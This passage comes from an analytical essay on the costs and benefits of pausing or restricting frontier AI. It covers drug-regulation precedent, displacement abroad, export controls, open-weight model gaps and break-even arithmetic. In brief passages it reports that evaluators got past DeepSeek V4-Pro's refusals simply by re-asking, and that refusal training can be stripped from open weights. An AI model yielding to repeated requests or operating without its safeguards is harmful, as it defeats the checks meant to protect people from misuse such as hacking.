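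The Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt told a Shanghai audience that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. A much more capable AI might change that. The measured results all come from older systems, so an analyst has only forecasts of the benefits that depend on restricted systems.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasts of medical benefits from AI have often been too optimistic. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists in the AI group of the MASAI trial still read every mammogram. In the early years of AI drug design, people widely quoted how quickly researchers had used a generative model to design compounds that block a protein called DDR1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports the criticism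 that this timeline left out the months or years spent developing the model.

Companies also have reasons to present the largest figure. Insilico's 2026 deals had a potential value of $7.3 billion by September, but much of that depends on drugs succeeding. The company's revenue in the first half of the year was $106 million.

Forecasts of what AI models can do have sometimes been too cautious. Many biologists were surprised in 2020 when the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as many laboratory methods. Forecasts have been too optimistic mostly about how quickly a capable model improves patients' health. These are only a few cases, and a proper correction would need a list of past forecasts and their outcomes. Until someone compiles one, an analyst should try several values of a, including very small ones, and report how the result changes.

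### How much of the delay reaches patients

The time it takes for new treatments to save lives does not imply that pausing AI would forgo few benefits. People who want to slow AI down often point out that clinical trials take years anyway. Bostrom similarly says that even AI systems close to human level would probably not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach enough people around the world.

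Suppose an AI system would design a drug by January 2030 and testing would take six years, so patients would get the drug in 2036. If a pause delayed the design by a year, patients would get it in 2037. The long testing period postpones the loss but does not shrink it, so f is still 100%.

A smaller fraction of a delay reaches patients when a later stage is already full. Suppose hospitals can start trials of 50 new drugs a year, and 200 good candidates are waiting. If no new candidates arrive for a year, hospitals test the ones in the queue and patients lose little, unless the missing drugs would have been much better than those waiting. Adoption can work the same way. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in early 2026, partly because counting interval cancers takes two years after screening. Hospitals still have to buy the software and train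 staff. If that takes years for the AI they already have, a newer system that is delayed by a year may reach patients no later than it would have without the delay.

A one-year halt may delay benefits by two years if research teams break up and companies have to hire again. The delay can also be shorter than the halt if researchers catch up afterwards. Bostrom lists a leap in capability after a pause as one of the pause's dangers, and an analyst who counts that danger should also count the medical progress that would come with the leap.

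A temporary restriction delays a treatment, and only the people who die waiting never receive it. If the treatment would prevent 620,000 deaths a year, a one-year delay results in 620,000 deaths in total, while a permanent ban results in 620,000 every year until someone finds another way to prevent them. The harm therefore depends as much on the length of the restriction as on the size of the annual benefit.

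A government can also speed up the later stages while it slows down AI. It could pay for more trial sites, or help hospitals introduce software like Transpara. If that saved more lives than were lost to the delay, patients would be better off, and the restriction could still reduce the target risk. Graham and Wiener would call this combination risk-superior, although a critic could fairly reply that a government can fund trials without restricting AI.

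### The precedent of drug approval

Economists have argued since the 1970s, usually about the FDA, over how many lives are lost when regulators delay a useful product. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of children, most of them in Europe, were born with severe limb defects because their mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to show that a drug worked, when they had previously only had to show that it was safe. The new law also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

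In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced if pre-1962 trends had continued. Companies actually introduced fewer than half that many. He valued the missing drugs by what patients would have paid for them, weighed this against the money saved on drugs that did not work, and concluded that the 1962 drug law had hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

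The weak point is the baseline, because companies may have been running out of easy discoveries at the same time. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas checked this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened without the American law, the law accounts for only the remaining factor of two.

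Later researchers measured the effects of drug regulation in lives or years of life. In 1985 Dale Gieringer estimated in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that each decade FDA delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths, while the agency's extra caution saved between 5,000 and 10,000 lives. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees so that the FDA can hire more reviewers and decide sooner. They estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and that, as an extreme upper bound, drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of 56,000.

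Philipson and colleagues derived their 2008 figures indirectly, by calculating the economic value of earlier access and converting it into years of life. They also studied faster reviews under the same standard of evidence, so their result doesn't show that a lower standard would have saved lives. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its new review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed this.

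In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the FDA should be for each disease. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. They found this too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment. Letting the chance rise to about 25% struck the best balance between approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the usual standard was too lax, and the best figure was under 2%.

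A uniform restriction on AI could have the same fault if it treated a model for designing cancer drugs like a model for writing advertisements. But the comparison with drugs is limited, because the FDA delays a particular product whose benefits researchers can estimate from trials, while a limit on training delays systems that nobody has built and so nobody can test. The dangers also differ, since a bad drug harms the people who take it, while the proposed halts are meant to prevent harm that could also reach people who never use AI.

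### "Richer is safer"

Restrictions also cost money, and some economists argue that lost income itself causes deaths. Aaron Wildavsky, whose case for resilience Sunstein rejected, summed up the idea in 1980 as "richer is safer". Wealthier people buy safer cars, better food and more medical care. Andreessen relies on a similar idea when he writes that everything good depends on growth.

The estimates of $7 million, $15 million and $50 million per death that Sunstein applied to arsenic come from this research. Ralph Keeney published the $7 million estimate in 1990, using statistics that link household income to death rates. In 1999 Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated $15 million after allowing for the effect of income on habits such as smoking and heavy drinking.

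In 1994, Viscusi used a different method to estimate that a rule causes one additional death for every $50 million it costs Americans. Their choices suggested that they would pay about $5 million to prevent one death, and he assumed that they spend about 10 cents of each extra dollar on health and safety. A $50 million cost would therefore cut that spending by $5 million, leading to one more death.

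The White House budget office used this reasoning in 1992 to hold up a rule on chemicals in workplace air. The rule would have saved 8 to 13 lives a year at a cost of $163 million. The office calculated that this cost would cause 22 deaths, or one for about every $7.5 million.

There are good reasons to distrust such sums. Illness makes people poor as well as the other way round, so the link between income and health partly reflects the effect of health on income. Graham and two colleagues found that lasting and temporary changes in income have very different effects on health. In 2000 the economist Christopher Ruhm found that American death rates tended to fall when unemployment rose. If a pause on AI caused a short recession, deaths could rise or fall, though a lasting loss of growth would be more worrying.

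Wiener counts deaths from lost income as part of a rule's cost rather than as a countervailing risk, because a countervailing risk would arise even if the rule were free. He notes that a central bank also lowers incomes when it raises interest rates, so the same calculation would attribute deaths to that decision. Vaccination and energy-saving measures can save money overall and still create risks, since vaccines make a few people ill and a well-sealed house can trap polluted air. He also gives the example of a person who takes shorter showers to save time and hot water and may be more likely to slip. Wiener worried that agencies would count the deaths from lost income and think they had dealt with side effects, while ignoring the others.

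Wiener's test also applies to forgone benefits. A patient who dies because a restriction delayed a drug would die even if the restriction cost nothing to enforce, so the death is a countervailing risk. The income that people lose because of the restriction is a cost.

An analyst who adds deaths from lost income to deaths from missing medicines may count part of the same loss twice. Suppose a restriction on AI lowers incomes by $100 billion a year. That implies about 14,000 deaths at Keeney's rate, 6,700 at one death per $15 million of lost income, and 2,000 at Viscusi's rate of one per $50 million. These rates describe Americans and use prices from the 1980s and 1990s, so today's figure for the United States would be lower. If the $100 billion already includes the value of the missing medicines, and the analyst has also counted the patients who went without them, the two counts overlap.

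## Counting activity that moves elsewhere or later

Restricted work does not always stop. A developer may move it abroad, someone else may take it over, or everyone may wait and then do it faster. This displaced activity brings back part of the target risk, which an analyst has to subtract from the restriction's benefit.

A restriction can move work to another place, as when a country limits large training runs and a company builds its next data centre abroad. It can move work to other people, as when a cautious developer stops and a less careful one hires its staff and wins its customers, or when people switch from a supervised chatbot to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run. A military exemption can have the same effect. A restriction can also move work to a later date, as when chips and methods accumulate during a halt and developers use them all at once afterwards.

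### How much displacement a restriction can absorb

The break-even rule for substitutes also applies to developers. Suppose a share s of the restricted work moves to people who are k times as dangerous per unit of work. The restriction then delivers

1 − s × k

of the risk reduction it would have achieved if all the work had stopped. If 40% of the work moves to developers who are one and a half times as dangerous, s × k is 0.6 and the restriction delivers 40% of its nominal gain.

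| Share of work that moves | Equally dangerous (k = 1) | 1.5 times as dangerous | 3 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | −20% |
| 70% | 30% | −5% | −110% |

A negative figure means that the restriction increases the risk. If the work moves to equally careful developers, displacement can shrink the gain but cannot reverse it. If it moves to developers who are three times as dangerous, the restriction increases the risk once more than a third of the work has moved.

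As with other substitutes, s includes only what the restriction adds, so training that a foreign company was already doing belongs in the baseline. The share can be negative. Suppose the foreign company learns from the restricted developer's models, and without them its own work falls by an amount equal to 20% of the restricted work. Then s is −0.2, and with k at 1.5, the restriction delivers 130% of its nominal gain.

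The formula leaves out the effect at the core of the argument from rivals. When a leading developer stops, a rival's work may become more dangerous even if it doesn't grow, because the rival now has a better chance of being first to build a very powerful system.

### Getting round a ban on use

The best-studied restriction on AI is a small one, Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority imposed it on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted it late that month, after OpenAI responded. Because the block was sudden and applied only in Italy, researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries.

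Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days, then returned to normal. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did the output of Italians who listed no organisation.

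Italians also looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' location, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that output had dropped because programmers were busy getting their access back.

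Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper, and the drop of one half, which people still quote, did not hold up as a general result. The replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output, though their chance of closing a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, perhaps because they spent less time dealing with ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, reports an 8.7% fall in Italian programmers' productivity just after the ban began.

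These results cannot give a value for s. If output hardly changed, programmers may have kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, switched to another tool, or never needed ChatGPT much. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard all remained available. Searches show that people were interested in getting round the ban but not how many succeeded, and many employers prohibit VPNs on work computers.

Longer bans show more clearly how often people get around such restrictions. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, among other places. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, with a classifier trained on words that early versions overused, such as "delve". By August 2023 about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries without official access. Scientists there may have wanted it more, since many write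 in English as a second language, but use was still higher in the restricted countries when the comparison covered only Asian countries where English is not an official language. For this kind of work, the block seems to have shifted nearly all the use it was supposed to stop to unofficial access.

A scientist who wants a chatbot's help with an abstract needs only an internet connection. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide or move. We can therefore learn little about a limit on training from evidence about banned chatbots.

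### What export controls displaced

American controls on chip sales are a closer test. Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and some of the demand went elsewhere. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with connections slow enough to stay just within the rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. The United States restricted the H800 in 2023. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

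Chinese companies have also turned to domestic suppliers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that DeepSeek was moving to Huawei chips while Zhipu, another developer, delayed new models. He expects Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind because of the controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

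Chinese AI has continued to develop under the controls, though substitutes have clearly not made up for the missing chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The controls explain only part of this gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so they would have bought fewer chips in any case. To calculate the displaced share, an analyst would need to estimate how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and then count the weaker, smuggled and domestic chips that replaced them.

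The controls may also cause harm later. They give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money to improve its chips. If China eventually makes enough good chips for itself, a future agreement that relies on counting chips from a few known suppliers will be harder to enforce.

### How far behind the alternatives are

How long a restriction on the leading American developers protects anyone depends on how soon others catch up. Several organisations have measured this. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models on an index that combines many tests, and lists its later estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability alone and reported its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

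| Source | Models behind the frontier | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Chinese | General | About 6½ months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

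The measured gaps differ partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on published and private tests, and finds that the published tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to published questions. A single test can mislead even more. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* said that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead, based on a ranking for front-end coding (the visible parts of websites and apps). Three months later, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was still half a year behind on hacking.

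The comparisons also use release dates, so if American companies hold back stronger models for months, their true lead is longer than the table shows.

In AISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI warns against assuming that open models will match the latest jumps as quickly. These results apply only to hacking.

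For misuse, k is probably well above 1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can often remove the training that makes it refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. A long attack run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though the Claude model got further. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

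Withholding a hacking model from the public therefore gives defenders about six months, which is useful if they use the time to repair systems. Without a plan to do so, the restriction mostly postpones the harm.

### The argument from rivals

American officials have argued against slowing down mainly by pointing to China. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (CBS News, September 2026). The strongest version of the argument is that, even though AI is dangerous, a pause by careful developers would only let a less careful, authoritarian government build dangerous systems first, and that government could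 then use them against everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows when a pause lowers the total risk. Suppose the leader's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if built at full speed and 15% if the leader pauses first, while the rival's system has a 30% chance. At full speed, the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first, so the total risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30%, or 21%. A pause lowers this total as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below 40%. Someone who thinks a rival victory would be a disaster even if its system worked might count it as twice as bad, at 60% instead of 30%, and the limit then drops to 20%. The dispute is largely about how much a pause raises the rival's chances.

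Whether a pause lets a rival take the lead depends on how long it lasts and how fast the rival moves without a leader to follow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's further estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Together, these estimates imply that the rival would advance at between a third and two thirds of the leader's usual speed. A three-month pause would then use up about a quarter of the lead, and the leader would still be ahead when it resumed.

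ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason why Chinese developers would slow down too, which is that they rely on American progress. They train on answers from American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy similar training material more cheaply. By its estimate, Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing, and China is short of chips.

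ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. But its figures, like the AI Futures Project's, are judgments about something that has never happened, and they support only a fairly short pause. Amodei's "extra year or two" is at least as long as the AI Futures Project thinks the rival needs to catch up, so a complete halt of that length would probably use up the whole lead unless the rival slowed too. Reducing the pace would use it up more slowly. The rival may also spend more than it does now if it sees a chance to overtake.

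Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet Union already had a weapons programme before 1969, so nobody can say how much of the later work the American decision caused. But the treaty had no inspections, and the secret work lasted for about two decades.

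Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known case that slowing down is feasible, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people have held back from many technologies despite their apparent value, including human cloning and geoengineering, often without a worldwide treaty. She also disputed that AI is an arms race. In an arms race, each side is better off with more weapons whatever the other does. If a system might kill its makers, building it first helps only when it is much safer than the rival's would be, and hurrying makes it less safe. In the example above, if the leader's hurried system were as dangerous as the rival's, winning would not lower the risk of catastrophe. A government that understands this has its own reasons to be careful, and warnings that persuade one government may persuade another. The weakness in her argument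 is that few of the technologies she lists offered companies as much money, or states as much power, as AI seems to offer now.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat the rival argument as a reason to restrict everyone. They compare a coordinated worldwide halt with an American government project that races for a lead. They rate the race high-risk for both loss of control and war, and the halt low-risk for both, though they admit the halt would be hard to implement. These ratings are their own judgments. The race has to keep its lead, avoid provoking an attack, and still produce a system its makers can control. A halt that included China would bring s close to zero for most large training runs, and the remainder would depend on how well inspectors could find secret runs.

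### When one company stops alone

The same argument applies between companies, and Anthropic changed its policy because of it. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research.

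Anthropic thinks s × k is large when one company pauses alone. This is plausible for customers, who can switch to a competitor within days. It is less clear for research, because competitors are already working as fast as their chips and staff allow. They would speed up mainly if they got the paused company's researchers or the computing power it rents. A company that stopped training stronger models but kept using its chips for customers and safety research would not give up either. It would still fall behind, and its safety researchers would eventually be studying weaker models than its competitors were selling.

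The new condition is also hard to meet. If leads last only a few months, hardly any company will have a significant one, and if all of them adopt the same rule, none will pause alone. OpenAI did pause in September 2026 despite competition, but it planned to do so only until new safeguards were ready. A pause to solve a harder problem could last much longer, and would need competitors to join or a government to make them.

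### Work that comes back faster

Bostrom lists a leap in capability among the dangers of a pause. The leap would come from a compute overhang, the stock of chips and better methods that builds up during the pause. When the pause ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models, and progress that would have taken years may take months. The pause has then moved some of the work into a shorter period, which leaves less time to test each model before the next.

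Gan's model can be used to calculate the size of this effect. In the model, progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed. A company's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing used for research doubles its speed. Suppose the company halts for a year at the start, then devotes the same share of its computing to research as it would have without the pause. After the pause, it has four times as much computing, so research starts at twice the original speed. The company then finishes the 18 months of progress in about 11 months, so the year's pause delays the final system by only about five months.

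Gan puts the extra computing to a different use. After a year's wait, the company could follow its original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and spend the difference on safety research. The same overhang can therefore make a pause safer or more dangerous, depending on what rules apply when it ends. (Whether a pause of a given length lowers the total risk is a separate calculation, which also depends on how productive the safety research is.)

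Both results depend on computing power continuing to grow at the same rate during the pause. No halt has lasted long enough to test this. Companies would still need chips to serve customers with existing models, but they might order fewer if they could not train new ones, and investors might lose interest.

There is better evidence that methods improve. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model scored 126 on its index. A version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 took about a fifth as much computing and scored 142. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scored 148. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 and may have taken 11 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Chinese developers made these gains while export controls kept them short of chips, so a limit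 on computing does not stop people from finding better methods, and may encourage them to look.

The figures probably overstate what would happen during a worldwide pause. The Chinese developers could learn from stronger American models and from large experiments that other companies had paid for. A worldwide pause would remove both, but a pause in one country would leave them available abroad.

Governments can reduce the jump in AI capabilities after a pause by ending the pause in stages. They could gradually raise the limit on training runs, or cap the share of computing that a company may spend on capability research, so that it could not use everything it had accumulated at once. To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, and much of the work on a new model could count as either.

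## Weighing the two sides

An analyst who has counted forgone benefits, substitute harms and displaced work still has to compare them with the risk that the restriction reduces. The two sides often differ in kind. For example, a restriction may slightly lower the chance that everyone dies but delay a drug for a group of cancer patients by a year.

### Seven ways in which risks differ

In 2020, looking back at *Risk vs. Risk*, Wiener named seven attributes that make risks hard to compare: probability, severity, population, uncertainty, type of impact, timing and distributional equity. Any of them can decide whether a restriction on AI is worthwhile.

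The benefit of a restriction depends on how much it reduces the probability and severity of harm. The risk of an AI catastrophe gives someone a strong reason to support a pause if they think it would cut that risk from 2% to 1%, but no reason if they think the risk would be 50% either way. If a rule halves the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks but doesn't reduce severe ones, such as attacks on hospitals, total harm falls by less than half.

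**Population.** Suppose a rule requires people to prove their identity before using a chatbot. It removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious harm for 50,000 vulnerable users, which prevents 50 injuries. If it also deters 100 million other people, and one in a million of them is injured by missing urgent medical advice, the rule causes 100 injuries. Wiener observed this in medicine, where preventive measures such as immunisation may expose far more people to side effects than treating the sick does.

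**Uncertainty.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a component that engineers have used for years with experts' estimates for a new type of component. Analysts can treat both as known probabilities to simplify a decision, but they need to keep updating the estimates for the new component. Waymo's rate of minor crashes is close to the first case, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is an extreme example of the second. A wide range of estimates favours options that a government can revise when it learns more, such as a six-month limit rather than a permanent ban, or a staged release rather than a general one. It does not in itself favour restriction or freedom.

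The harms on the two sides can differ in type. Many people consider a deliberate killing worse than a death from disease, and some harms do not involve death at all. If enforcing an AI pause requires inspectors to read researchers' private messages, someone must decide how much loss of privacy a given reduction in risk justifies.

Analysts often discount future harms, giving them less weight than present ones. Suppose a limit on AI causes 60 deaths now and saves 100 lives in 20 years. Without discounting, it saves 40 lives on balance. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 100 later lives count as 55, and the limit looks harmful. At 1.5%, they count as 74, and it looks worthwhile. Bostrom uses both rates in his models, so the choice between them is well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

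**Distributional equity.** The people who gain from a restriction may not be the people who lose. This matters so much for a pause on AI that a fuller discussion follows the arithmetic.

### Lives, years or money

The choice of unit can also change the conclusion. Suppose restricting a medical chatbot would cause 100 deaths among people aged about 80, each with eight years left in rather poor health, and prevent 30 deaths among people aged about 25, each with 55 years left. Measured in deaths, the restriction would do more harm than good. Measured in life-years, it would do more good than harm, saving 1,650 and losing 800. The same is true in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a weight for health, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. With weights of 0.7 for the older group and 0.9 for the younger, the restriction would save 1,485 QALYs and lose 560.

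| Unit | Lost | Saved | The restriction looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 100 | 30 | Harmful |
| QALYs | 560 | 1,485 | Worthwhile |
| Money, at $10 million a death | $1 billion | $300 million | Harmful |
| Money, at $100,000 a QALY | $56 million | $149 million | Worthwhile |

Converting to money does not settle the disagreement between lives and QALYs, because the analyst still has to choose which of them to price.

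Counting lives gives a death at 25 the same weight as a death at 85. The Harvard figures for hospital injuries, extrapolated to the whole United States, imply over 150,000 deaths a year, more than car crashes and workplace accidents combined. But many of those patients were old and already very ill, so Wiener thought it plausible that a typical death from treatment took away fewer years of life than a typical death in a crash. The Harvard researchers did not estimate the years of life lost.

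QALYs take account of age and illness, but the weights depend on whom researchers ask. Researchers can ask people how much of a year they would give up for excellent health. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up a month at most, which implies a weight of at least 0.92 for their own condition. People who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time. QALYs also give less weight to a year saved for someone with a chronic illness than to a year saved for someone healthy.

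Adding QALYs together also assumes that ten extra years are worth as much to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390 as to someone who would die at 30. Most people disagree, and Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. The assumption makes little difference for a psoriasis pill, but it matters a good deal when advocates of faster AI development promise centuries of extra life.

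Measuring harms in money lets an analyst count lost wages and fraud along with deaths. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, a cost-benefit analysis begins by deciding who has "standing", meaning whose gains and losses count. A ban on exporting medical AI looks much better if foreign patients' losses don't count. The analyst then puts a money value on each person's gains and losses, usually what they would pay, which gives poor people less weight because they can pay less. Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count and How Much* (2022), from a blog on environmental law, notes that American agencies avoid part of this problem by valuing every death at the same figure, although economic theory does not really justify that. The total still doesn't show who bears the costs.

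In his review of the book, Esty distinguishes a "hard" approach, which prices everything and decides by the total, from a "soft" one, which treats the comparison as one consideration among others. Environmentalists feared the hard approach would ignore whatever is difficult to price, such as a fine view. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) replies to critics of this kind that the fault lies with biased users, not the technique, which people can apply with Kantian values (roughly, duties owed to persons) as well as utilitarian ones. This fairly answers the charge that cost-benefit analysis always serves industry, but even an honest analyst must choose a unit, and in the chatbot example that choice determines the result.

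The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, took a softer approach in a framework for the Food and Drug Administration. The framework describes very different dangers using the same set of public health consequences, and the Academies meant it to supplement other considerations. An analyst of AI could likewise report lives, years of life and money side by side, along with effects on freedom that have no agreed unit, and point out where they lead to different conclusions.

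### A one-year pause, worked through

Suppose all governments stop the training of new frontier models for a year and let people go on using existing ones. The only real figures in this example are the world's population, 8.2 billion, and the number of people who die each year, 62 million. All the other inputs are hypothetical:

- Without the pause, developers would carry on at full speed.
- The models would have prevented 1% of all deaths, and the whole year's delay reaches patients, so 620,000 people die because of it.
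- A catastrophe would kill everyone alive.
- No work moves elsewhere, and other side effects and side benefits cancel out.

The pause breaks even when the expected number of lives it saves equals the number it costs:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe = deaths from delay ÷ deaths in a catastrophe

If a pause in frontier AI would lead to 620,000 deaths, it breaks even by lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 620,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.0076 percentage points. A pause that lowered the chance from 10% to 9.99% would therefore be worthwhile. If frontier AI would instead have prevented every death on earth, the pause would lead to 62 million deaths and would have to lower the chance by 0.76 points, from 10% to 9.24%.

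Now suppose that 40% of the work moves to developers who are 1.5 times as dangerous. As in the earlier displacement calculation, the pause then achieves only 40% of its nominal risk reduction, so the nominal reduction must be 2.5 times as large to break even, at 0.019 or 1.9 points. For consistency, the analyst should also consider that 40% of the useful work may continue elsewhere. If it does, the delay results in 372,000 deaths instead of 620,000, and the lower break-even figure falls from 0.019 to 0.011 points.

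| Deaths from the delay, before displacement | No displacement | Risk moves, benefits do not | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,500 | 0.00019 points | 0.00047 | 0.00028 |
| 620,000 | 0.0076 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 6.2 million | 0.076 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 62 million | 0.76 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The number of deaths from delay is very uncertain, and the highest estimate in the table is 4,000 times the lowest. Even so, whether the pause is justified depends mostly on how much it changes the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that chance is 10%, and that a year of extra safety research would remove a twentieth of it, expects a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. Without displacement, that reduction justifies the pause in every row except the last.

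Nobody knows this input well enough to tell whether it is positive or negative. In the earlier example of a leader and a rival, full speed carried a total risk of 21%. If a pause raised the rival's chance of finishing first to 35%, the total would fall to 20.25%. If it raised that chance to 45%, the total would rise to 21.75%. So a ten-point difference in the guess about the rival determines whether a pause lowers or raises the risk by 0.75 points. Either change is about a hundred times the break-even figure of 0.0076 points. No developer or government has run a long pause that could show which guess is better.

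Changing the unit matters less. Bostrom assumes the average person has about 40 years left. If the people who die during the delay would have gained only ten years each, counting life-years instead of lives lowers the break-even figure from 0.0076 to 0.0019 points. If AI would have made them young again, they lose as much as anyone else, and the figure goes back up. Counting possible future people would lower it much further. The calculation also takes the length of the pause as given. Finding the best length requires a model in which the danger falls as safety research proceeds. Either way, someone must be willing to state a probability.

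### Who loses from delay, and who bears the risk

Totals hide a conflict between people of different ages. Suppose an 85-year-old has a 10% chance of dying within a year and a healthy 20-year-old has a 0.07% chance. Suppose also that superintelligence would save both of them if it went well, and that waiting a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The 20-year-old should want to wait, but the 85-year-old would face a 10% chance of dying during the wait in exchange for that one-point reduction.

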